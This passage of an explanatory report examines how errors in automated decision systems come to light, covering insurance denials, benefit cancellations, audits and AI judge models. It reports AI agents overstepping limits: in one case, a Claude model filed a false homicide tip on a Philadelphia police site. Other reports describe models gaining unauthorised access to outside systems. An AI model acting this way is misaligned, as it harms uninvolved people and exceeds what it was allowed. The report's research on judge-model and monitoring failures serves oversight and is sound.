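These numbers aren't far from the real ones in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that now cover more than half of the people on Medicare. The plans can require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that in 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed. To find out how many denials were wrong, appealed or not, the office drew a random sample of prior authorization denials issued by 15 large insurers in one week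 of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's rules, and doctors where necessary, reviewed 247 of them.

They concluded that 13.3% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, so ordinary Medicare would probably have approved them. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8.9% to 19.3%, but even the top of that range is far below 75%. The 75% figure isn't perfectly comparable, since it comes from earlier years and includes refusals to pay for treatment patients had already received.

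The same sample suggests that appeals corrected few of the wrong denials. Of all the denials, 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months. For that one week, this comes to about 343 reversals out of 1,631 wrong denials, so roughly four in five wrong denials were still in force three months later. Every wrongly denied patient in the sample who appealed won.

The insurers have a partial defence. Some applied their own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the government's guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell whether each of these denials broke the rules. An insurer can also correctly deny a request because documents are missing, then reverse the decision when the doctor sends them. But in some of the sampled cases, the insurer had asked for documents that were already in the file.

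In Michigan, the ordinary reversal rate was misleading in the other direction, because it was too low. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. An official who used this rate to judge MiDAS would have guessed that fewer than half of its fraud findings were wrong, but the agency later reversed 85% of the automated ones. The 41% is also a poor guide because it covers many decisions that had nothing to do with MiDAS.

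Appeals can still show what kind of mistake a system makes. When one insurer refused to pay $668 for a prostate cancer patient's radiation therapy, the clinic sent proof that it had obtained approval. The insurer discovered that its software had misread the dates the approval covered. It paid the claim and corrected the software, though it could as easily have paid without correcting it.

### Medicare Advantage in 2024 and 2025

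The latest figures show the same pattern of few appeals and many reversals. They don't measure unread pipelines directly, because insurers employ clinical staff to review requests, and the figures don't separate decisions by how much software was involved. But anyone judging a fully automated system by its appeals will face the same problems.

The most complete figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF. Insurers received 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

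Multiplying the last two figures shows that insurers overturned about 9% of all denials on appeal. They upheld about 2%, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, about 3.6 million denials. If every appeal reached the right answer, and every overturned denial had been wrong from the start, then at least 9% of all denials were wrong. If all the unappealed denials were wrong too, the figure would be 98%. The appeals can't narrow this range. The true figure is presumably much closer to 9%, but that is a guess based on the 2019 sample.

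KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The 2024 figures covered all Medicare Advantage insurers and included urgent requests, so comparing the two years doesn't show that insurers denied a larger share of requests in 2025 or overturned a smaller share of appealed denials. Insurers were only required to publish percentages, so one that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

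Reversal rates differ a lot across the three types of post-hospital care in the table. The denial rates come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported the first two reversal rates, and the third comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

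| Type of care | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

Skilled nursing decisions look the worst when judged by reversals and the best when judged by denials, so neither column alone shows where insurers were most often wrong. Insurers may have more reason to defend denials on appeal for long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, the most expensive of these services, or those denials may have been better founded.

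Of every 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers denied 120. Patients and providers appealed about 22 of those denials (18%), and insurers reversed all but one. The other 98 denials stood. The HHS Office of Inspector General said the extremely high reversal rate raised concerns about those as well. That concern is reasonable, since it is unlikely that nearly every mistake was among the 22. But the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the share of the 98 that were wrong was probably lower than 95%.

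The reversal rate also depends on what happens when an appeal fails. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, has no such automatic step, and the insurers in KFF's 2025 data overturned 47% of appealed denials, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. If so, part of their higher reversal rate comes from this more careful review rather than from worse initial decisions.

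Medicare is running a pilot to collect figures for each plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The figures will make it easier to spot a service with unusual denials, but someone will still have to read a sample of the files to find out whether the unappealed denials were right.

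## When another AI model is the only reader

Reading case files is slow, so organisations increasingly give the job to a second AI model. One model writes a summary, a decision or a piece of code, and another scores it, shortens it or acts on it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) note in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that automated workflows also pass plans, drafts and rewrites from one step to the next without anyone reading them. Researchers usually call a model that evaluates another model's output a judge. A process with a judge but no human reader is still an unread pipeline, although it has some kind of check.

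At large volumes, people may be unable to do the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them. But even an accurate model can't find errors in files it never receives. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed a whole set of transcripts, one of which turned out to contain another such incident.

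### Can a model have automation bias?

If automation bias is defined only by behaviour, a model shows it when it accepts a tool's wrong answer without checking.

The usual explanations for automation bias fit a language model less well than a person. Psychologists trace the human bias largely to attention, which competing work draws away from the instruments people are monitoring. A language model has no manual task competing for its attention and doesn't get bored after half an hour. It also makes little sense to call a model negligent. If it approves a bad decision, the people who decided that its approval was enough are responsible, and their mistake may be institutional over-reliance.

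Models can also adopt an answer that they are able to recognize as wrong, which seems to be rare in people. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured separately whether a model could judge a proposed answer and whether it would use that answer. The proposed answer might be a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, being able to spot a wrong answer often made little difference to whether a model adopted it. On one type of logic problem, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In the space-capsule experiment, by contrast, only one of the eleven students who accepted a wrong diagnosis knew about the contradiction.

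That comparison is loose because the models checked and answered in separate trials, so a model that adopted a wrong answer hadn't necessarily just rejected it. But the researchers also looked inside some of the networks. In a Llama model, they found a signal for whether the proposed answer was valid, and changing that signal barely changed the model's decision. In a Gemma model, changing the corresponding signal did affect the decision. The gap between checking an answer and using the result therefore seems real in some models and smaller in others.

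Kawada and Kellis also found that models more readily accept wrong answers they were already likely to give themselves. This is a reason to worry about a judge that resembles the model it is judging, since it is most likely to accept the errors they share.

"Automation bias" is therefore a reasonable name for how these models behave, but it doesn't explain well why they behave that way. Remedies that work on people still need to be tested on models. For instance, students who saw the aid fail early stayed careful for the rest of the session, but a model that starts each case with no memory of the previous one can't learn from a failure in that way.

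### Models check warnings more than assurances

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat the output of a static-analysis tool, a program that inspects code for defects without running it. They used 916 pairs of functions, which are short pieces of a program. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. In 16,572 audits, eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies judged whether a function was safe.

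The researchers varied only the tool's notes, which were true, false or absent. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, which contained only an instruction to leave the function. The model had the code, so it could have found the contradiction by reading that line.

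DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%, apparently because they prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. When Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on seven more models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points, and false alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any.

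The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim directly, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually check an assurance, then, but seldom did so unless asked. A few models were exceptions, including one that labeled nearly every function unsafe, so false alarms could change few of its answers and it was unlikely to accept an assurance.

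The most obvious remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Liu and Gao tried several ways of doing this, and the table shows the two most promising.

| Method | Functions and model | Flaws caught despite false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | First set, DeepSeek | 64% → 82% |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | New functions, DeepSeek | 38% → 45% (may be chance) |
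| Check each claim in a separate step, then show the model which ones the code contradicts | New functions, DeepSeek | 54% → 66% |
| Check each claim in a separate step, then show the model which ones the code contradicts | New functions, Qwen-plus | 78% → 84% (may be chance) |

Rewording seemed very successful on the functions the researchers used to choose it, but that success didn't hold up on other functions. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note helped less than rewording, even on the first set. Printing the contradicting line next to a false assurance made no difference. Removing all assurances wasn't a good solution either, because the true ones helped the model find flaws.

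The separate step worked better, at least for one model, and did no harm when the notes were true, but it roughly doubles the number of model runs in the pipeline. Hiding the refuted claims helped less than telling the model that the code contradicted them.

The researchers made up the false notes, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tools give false assurances. It also used short, isolated functions and no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Even so, false assurances are worse than false alarms in a pipeline that no person reads, because they end checking instead of prompting more of it.

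A report can mislead its next reader in much the same way by leaving something out. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule (a small growth that may or may not be dangerous) and a more urgent finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four models mentioned the urgent finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

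The models followed their instructions, but that would justify leaving out an emergency only if Shin had tested just the strictest instruction, which told them to mention nothing but the nodule. Shin also tested less strict ones, and a doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule would want to hear about an emergency on the same scan. If the output omits the emergency and the next reader is a program that schedules follow-up appointments, the patient may only get an appointment for the nodule in three months.

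In a smaller test of three more powerful models, GPT-5 never mentioned the urgent finding when asked about the nodule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. These are no longer the newest models, and their results differ so much that an organisation would have to test the particular model it uses.

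Shin gave a second model GPT-4o mini's reports on 24 cases, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any missing critical finding. GPT-4o mini had left out all 24 urgent findings, and the second model caught every one. The second model also raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases that had no urgent finding. The samples were small, the cases were invented, and other language models did the scoring.

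### What a judge needs to see

Shin's second reader had the original description as well as the report. If it had been given only a tidy report about a nodule, it could hardly have detected what was missing.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of a judge in that position. Someone asked an AI system what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The system looked up three passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

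Using a better judge model didn't make up for missing source material. On one collection of texts, where guessing would score 50%, three judges at very different prices scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. In another test, the judge found almost as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with all of it.

In the invented benefit case, a judge that read only the letter to the woman would probably have approved it as clear and polite. To do better, it would have needed the two payroll entries, but not her entire file.

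A judge model's mistakes do more damage if another model acts on them automatically. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its own answers after different kinds of feedback, then used a program to score the results.

| Feedback before one round of revision | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| A judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
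| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A report of errors known to be correct | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction-following test, answers had to meet requirements such as a word limit. After feedback from the judge without the material, the model fixed 90 requirements it had missed but broke 331 it had already met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke only 56. In a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell over successive rounds of feedback from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

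The judge in that test had no access to the task, which would be unusual in practice. In a more realistic follow-up, it received the user's request without the detailed requirements, and its feedback still lowered the score by 8 percentage points. The smaller losses in the other two columns are less certain, and the one for arithmetic may be due to chance. A second judge model also lowered all three scores without the relevant material and raised all three with it.

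Revising can do harm even without a judge. When told only to revise, the model spoiled 69 of 265 correct arithmetic solutions. Kumar and colleagues guess that a model can reread an instruction to check whether it has followed it, but has nothing new to consult when it rechecks a finished sum. Of the predictions they wrote down in advance, they tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set, so their measurements deserve more confidence than their theory.

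This makes the false alerts from Shin's second reader more concerning. A doctor can dismiss a false alert in a few seconds. But if the first model rewrites its report after every alert, some correct reports will probably get worse. A pipeline that revises automatically should be able to leave an answer unchanged, and someone should measure how many correct answers the revisions make worse.

### When the tests pass and a user notices

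Unlike these experiments, a running system has no known right answer, and its errors come to light in less orderly ways. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which use language models to write digests and send them to the user as messages.

The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are automatic tests of individual parts, and 827 other checks, but most of the failures triggered none of them. Wu estimates that roughly 70% of the failures came to light when a person looked at the product as a user and noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

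In one case, a malformed character in web text caused a request to a language model to fail. A logging mistake then stored the error messages in place of the summaries of notes that the next model was supposed to read. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. An older kind of program would probably have crashed or printed the error messages, and either would have been easier to spot.

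Some of the checks had failed silently too. For months, 67 of them ran no code and passed every time. During the 60-day failure of backups to an external disk, the diagnostic tools didn't have permission to inspect the disk. They returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

Wu also added a model that reviews the previous day's messages. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also made mistakes, such as once flagging a message as cut off when it wasn't. This is some evidence that a model can take over part of the user's role, and that somebody then has to check the model.

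The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to other systems, because it comes from a single one with an unusually attentive owner. Wu counted only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so the tests were bound to look ineffective. Wu and an AI collaborator also classified the failures themselves, and the count leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet. But a person did read this system's final output, which doesn't happen in a fully unread pipeline. If the digest about Hugging Face had gone to another model instead, it would have arrived as fluent text on a plausible subject, with no sign that it had started as an error message.

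### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI agents can also send their output to people outside the organisation that runs them. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case when it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

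Nobody had forwarded the tip to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

The detection delay was 81 days for the police and at most 81 days for Anthropic, since that period includes any time between the company's discovery of the tip and its call to the police. The police objected that Anthropic had taken months to inform them (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

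The harm seems to have been small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, including sending sensitive forms on real websites, and reports that the cases found had "minimal real-world impact". The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, but it also kept the tip from the people outside Anthropic most likely to notice something odd and complain.

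A judge that reviewed the agent's transcripts every night could have shortened the delay to a day if somebody had asked it to look for forms sent to real organisations. It couldn't have stopped this tip, because that would have required a check before the agent submitted the form.

Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. That should reduce the number of false forms, but it doesn't shorten the delay before recipients find out about them. If a model sent one false form a day, it would send 81 before the first recipient found out.

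## What public audits found

Complaints and appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contests. Public auditors have a better chance of finding the rest because they can ask for an agency's records even when nobody has complained. However, most audits so far have examined how agencies check their decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

### Sweden's 121 million automated decisions

Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies, which made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of these without an official's involvement, using fixed rules rather than AI.

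The auditors looked closely at decisions on parental benefit, individual income tax and learner's permits. Automation had given people faster decisions. Administrative costs fell in all three areas, but the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Automation had also made treatment more equal, because every case went through the same automatic checks. The auditors recommended that the Transport Agency consider automating more of its work on learner's permits.

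The auditors were less satisfied with how the agencies followed up on decisions. The agencies worked systematically to make sure their software ran properly, but they did little to find out whether the fully automated decisions had been correct. Their manual checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error were also inadequate. An error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant 121,000 wrong fully automated decisions in a year.

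*Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021), a report by the Swedish parliament's constitution committee (Konstitutionsutskottet), gives more detail on the audit. All but one of the agencies surveyed had discovered errors in their automated processes. They learned of wrong decisions through a call from a member of the public or a case officer as often as through their own follow-up. Relying on calls is a poor way to find overpayments in particular, since a parent who receives too much has little reason to call.

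The auditors tested basic legal certainty in three ways: whether the system treated like cases alike, whether its decisions were predictable, and whether the agency documented them as well as it documented officials' decisions. These tests are sensible, but a program that applies the wrong rule to everybody can pass all three. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have passed the first two.

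The government welcomed the audit but agreed only in part that agencies needed more guidance, and it declined to give the state's digital agency the special assignment the auditors had recommended. It said the audited agencies were already improving their controls and that it would follow up through its normal dealings with them. In its response, the government did not commit to finding out how many automated decisions were wrong. In April 2021 the committee proposed that parliament file the report.

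### How Australia changed a law and kept the software

In Australia, many people on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so. Someone who gets five demerits enters a "penalty zone" if officials judge them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs a week's payment, and the second two weeks'. After the third, the system cancels the payment, and the person must reapply and go four weeks without payments.

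An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment. This matched the law until April 2022, because the law said the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon.

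Nobody changed the software or told the officers to consider the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellations were therefore unlawful. They affected 964 people before the government paused them in July 2024. In every case a person decided only about the excuse, and the computer made the decision to cancel, which took effect before anyone had considered it.

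The mistake began with a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy. Its policy staff wanted the amendment to support existing practice and assumed the department's lawyers knew the process was automated. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant, and did not consider its effect on automated cancellations. Services Australia noticed the change from "must" to "may" in a draft and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet and discuss it and other points. The department replied that it expected no changes to policies or processes. The Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again.

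### Why quality assurance missed it

The department reviewed demerits and compliance histories, trained decision-makers, and tested its software before each release. Services Australia had a team that investigated serious harm to customers and a system for checking the quality of decisions. None of these measures caught the error in the 17 months before outside lawyers noticed it.

The department's reviews and training dealt mainly with what officers decided, not what the computer did afterwards. Its tests checked the software against the department's "business rules", the instructions programmers work from. Those rules still required cancellation, so the software passed. The Ombudsman found no assurance that the tests also checked the software against the law.

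Services Australia's quality checks were supposed to identify decisions that the law didn't support. But the agency believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, and a checker who shared that belief would have had no reason to flag a cancellation. The team that investigated serious harm looked for signs of poor administration, and it probably would not have counted a cancellation as one, for the same reason. More checks of this kind would not have helped, however careful they were, because somebody needed to start with the Act and then check whether the code followed it.

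The outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on July 4. In the Ombudsman's view, the department knew enough to act once it had the draft, and by continuing the cancellations it passed the risk to job seekers. It didn't announce the pause at the time, and it didn't contact the people affected until June 2025. Someone who lost a payment in April 2022 could have waited more than three years to learn that the decision was unlawful.

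In September 2024 the department paused another type of automatic cancellation, which applied to people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks. The system cancelled 45 more payments this way after the pause, because of errors in the department's internal processes.

### Unlawful decisions and wrong ones

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December, examined how the department tried to fix the problems. The department had decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the new discretion properly. By December 1 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,450 each on average.

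All 985 cancellations (some people had more than one) were unlawful. By the department's own reckoning, only about 68% of the people affected should have kept their money, so an auditor who tested outcomes would report a lower failure rate than one who tested legality.

The Ombudsman didn't accept that the remaining third had no claim, since they had also lost their income through an unlawful decision. He found the department's approach neither fair nor reasonable, partly because people who wanted more compensation had to find evidence of losses from up to three years earlier. This was hard for many of them. Nearly a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service. The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

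The second report also contains data on the decisions that fed the automated system. Private employment companies reported failures by people in the penalty zone, and officers at Services Australia discussed each report they investigated with the job seeker. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they investigated 18,170 reports and rejected 27% of them. Common reasons were illness and confusion over the date, time or place of an appointment. These investigations were a routine step before a penalty and took place without an appeal, so the 27% is better evidence of how often the companies' reports were wrong than a reversal rate on appeal would be. However, an officer could also reject a report for reasons the company could not have known.

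### An error rate of less than 0.01%

The department had also hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concluded that the firm could not provide assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the system's decisions. Years of quick fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code, and nobody could trace the program's rules back to the law.

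The department had publicly described three incidents as "IT defects". Together, the incidents harmed 1,326 people, for example by keeping them in the penalty zone too long. Deloitte found that in two of the three, the code worked as its designers intended but the design was wrong. This made the reviewers more confident that the system was technically stable, and less confident in what it was doing.

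Even so, Deloitte argued against suspending the whole scheme. It put the detected error rate at less than 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for people processing data by hand. This comparison isn't a good argument for keeping a large benefits system running while engineers repair it, though there are others that are. The 1,326 people include only those harmed by faults already found, and exclude the 964 unlawful cancellations. Getting below 0.01% apparently requires counting each of the 640,000 people in the system once a month for five years, or about 38 million chances for error. Most of those people faced no penalty in a typical month, so there was no penalty to get wrong. Dividing by the 640,000 people instead gives about 0.2%, which still counts only known faults.

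Deloitte reissued the statement in September 2025 to correct faulty citations. In a letter about the longer accompanying report, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HMRC, the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but some move abroad and don't report it. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office check claimants against airline passenger records and identify anyone who seemed to have left for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the results.

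Both departments knew that the travel records could not prove where somebody lived. The records listed people who had planned to fly, whether or not they boarded, and missed people who flew out but returned by ferry or train. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one wrongly flagged family had turned back when their child had a seizure at the departure gate. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first looked up each claimant in PAYE, the payroll tax system. HMRC took no action against anyone who still had a job in the UK.

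HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The government said in a written answer to UK Parliament (2025) that the purpose was "to streamline the process". The National Audit Office heard that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers, and it judged the check too complicated for them. HMRC staff made the decision at a workshop in May, without a formal risk assessment.

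By the end of October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families. It suspended each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked the claimant to prove they lived in the UK. For trips to most European countries, claimants received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
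| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, HMRC used the payroll check to clear people before stopping their payments. In the rollout, it reintroduced a simpler version only after the suspensions had caused an outcry. During the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 14,156 families, or 59%, whose claims it later accepted (the second and third rows combined).

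The missing check explains only some of the wrongly stopped payments. It would have spared roughly the 5,327 families it later cleared, but nearly half of the other 18,467 were also eligible. There had been some warning in the pilot, when HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 people and found that 39% of them were eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because its other child benefit enquiries did worse. A 39% error rate may be tolerable when a wrong match only leads to a letter, but it is much harder to defend when the family loses its money first.

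The 59% isn't an exact error rate either. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved abroad. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been entitled to the money. The count has also changed. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December, while in March HMRC put the number of incorrect suspensions at about 13,700. The National Audit Office has the latest count, but it used HMRC's unaudited figures and didn't examine individual claims, so the count depends on HMRC's own judgments.

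A second change, which HMRC hadn't planned, went unnoticed until after the rollout had begun. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the new data went back five years. The share of claimants whom the Home Office flagged stayed about the same, so the figure staff were watching looked normal. Among other problems, the longer period made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child who hadn't been born when the parent was abroad.

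HMRC learned of the wider problem from phone calls, which rose sharply in early October, and then from MPs and the press. Complaints about child benefit as a whole didn't rise, probably because 23,794 families are a tiny share of 6.9 million. As at Knight Capital, HMRC didn't stop as soon as it learned of the problem. It realised around mid-October that it had to act, but in the week beginning October 20 it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month.

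HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme and that staff had made important decisions at too low a level. The Treasury Committee of MPs called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee, which has its own inquiry. The National Audit Office concluded in June 2026 that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to and had damaged public trust, but that it should keep trying new ways to tackle fraud. HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million. It had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

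HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check back in place. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. HMRC began with 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked every one.

### Auditors have to know that a system exists

HMRC told the auditors that it hadn't used automated decision-making, because its staff had decided to suspend each payment. That may be accurate, but with the payroll check gone, those staff had little besides the travel match to go on, so the arrangement looks a lot like nominal review. HMRC would probably also have left these suspensions off any list of its automated decisions.

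A California law passed in 2023 requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with serious effects, such as access to housing, jobs or health care. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies what they used. Its first report, in 2025, listed no high-risk systems.

That result is hard to believe. In late 2020 the state's unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims after fraud-scoring software marked them as suspicious, and more than half later proved legitimate. An agency can honestly leave out a system like this if it believes the software only advises and its staff decide. The total can therefore change from year to year because agencies read the definition differently, even if they are running the same software. A longer list might be a good sign if it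 means agencies have begun to recognise which of their systems meet the definition.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements, which covered responsibility for the system, model and data quality, privacy, security and ethics. The other six had failings ranging from weak control over the algorithm's performance to a risk of bias. The court had picked algorithms that affect citizens, so this proportion is not an estimate for all government algorithms.

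In 2024 the court asked 70 public bodies which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they reported 433. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Because the survey covered only AI, it would have missed most of Sweden's automated decisions, which used no AI.

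### What each audit tested

Only some of these audits could have found a wrong decision. The table shows what each one compared and what kind of error it could miss.

| Audit | What the auditors tested | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish National Audit Office | Whether agencies had procedures for finding errors, and whether the process was consistent and documented | The procedures exist, but the decisions are wrong |
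| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | Whether each algorithm met a list of requirements | The algorithm meets them and is wrong about a particular person |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Whether the cancellations complied with the law | The decision is lawful but rests on false information |
| Deloitte | Whether the software matched the law and policy | The software matches, but someone enters the wrong data |
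| National Audit Office | How HMRC ran the scheme, and what HMRC later decided about each claim | HMRC gets the second decision wrong too |

Audits of procedures cost the least and can cover millions of decisions at once. They are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. An agency that never follows up its decisions cannot know its error rate, and the Swedish auditors could establish this lack of follow-up without opening many files. But before 2023, an auditor could have confirmed that both Australian agencies had software tests, staff training and quality reviews, even though every cancellation was unlawful.

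A legal audit can be very efficient when a fixed rule is at fault. By comparing one word in the Act with what the program did, the Ombudsman could tell that all 985 cancellations were unlawful without reading any of them. An auditor would learn much less about a language model this way, because it doesn't apply one rule to everyone.

To find out how often individual decisions are wrong, somebody has to decide some of them again. Michigan did this for MiDAS's fraud findings, and US health inspectors did it for a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials. HMRC came close by eventually reconsidering every suspension, but its enquiries covered only families the travel data had flagged, so they provide no information about claimants who had moved abroad without being flagged.

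Rereading files also has a weakness, because the result depends on the standard the readers apply. If the Australian department had given a random sample of its cancellations to experienced staff with the usual guidance, the staff would probably have approved most of them, because the guidance contained the same mistake as the software.

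## Error rates in hiring, exam marking and content moderation

Rereading a decision reveals an error only if the reader knows the right answer. In hiring there is often no right answer, because two good recruiters can disagree about a candidate, but a tester can still check for errors by submitting the same application twice. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

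### One CV, many scores

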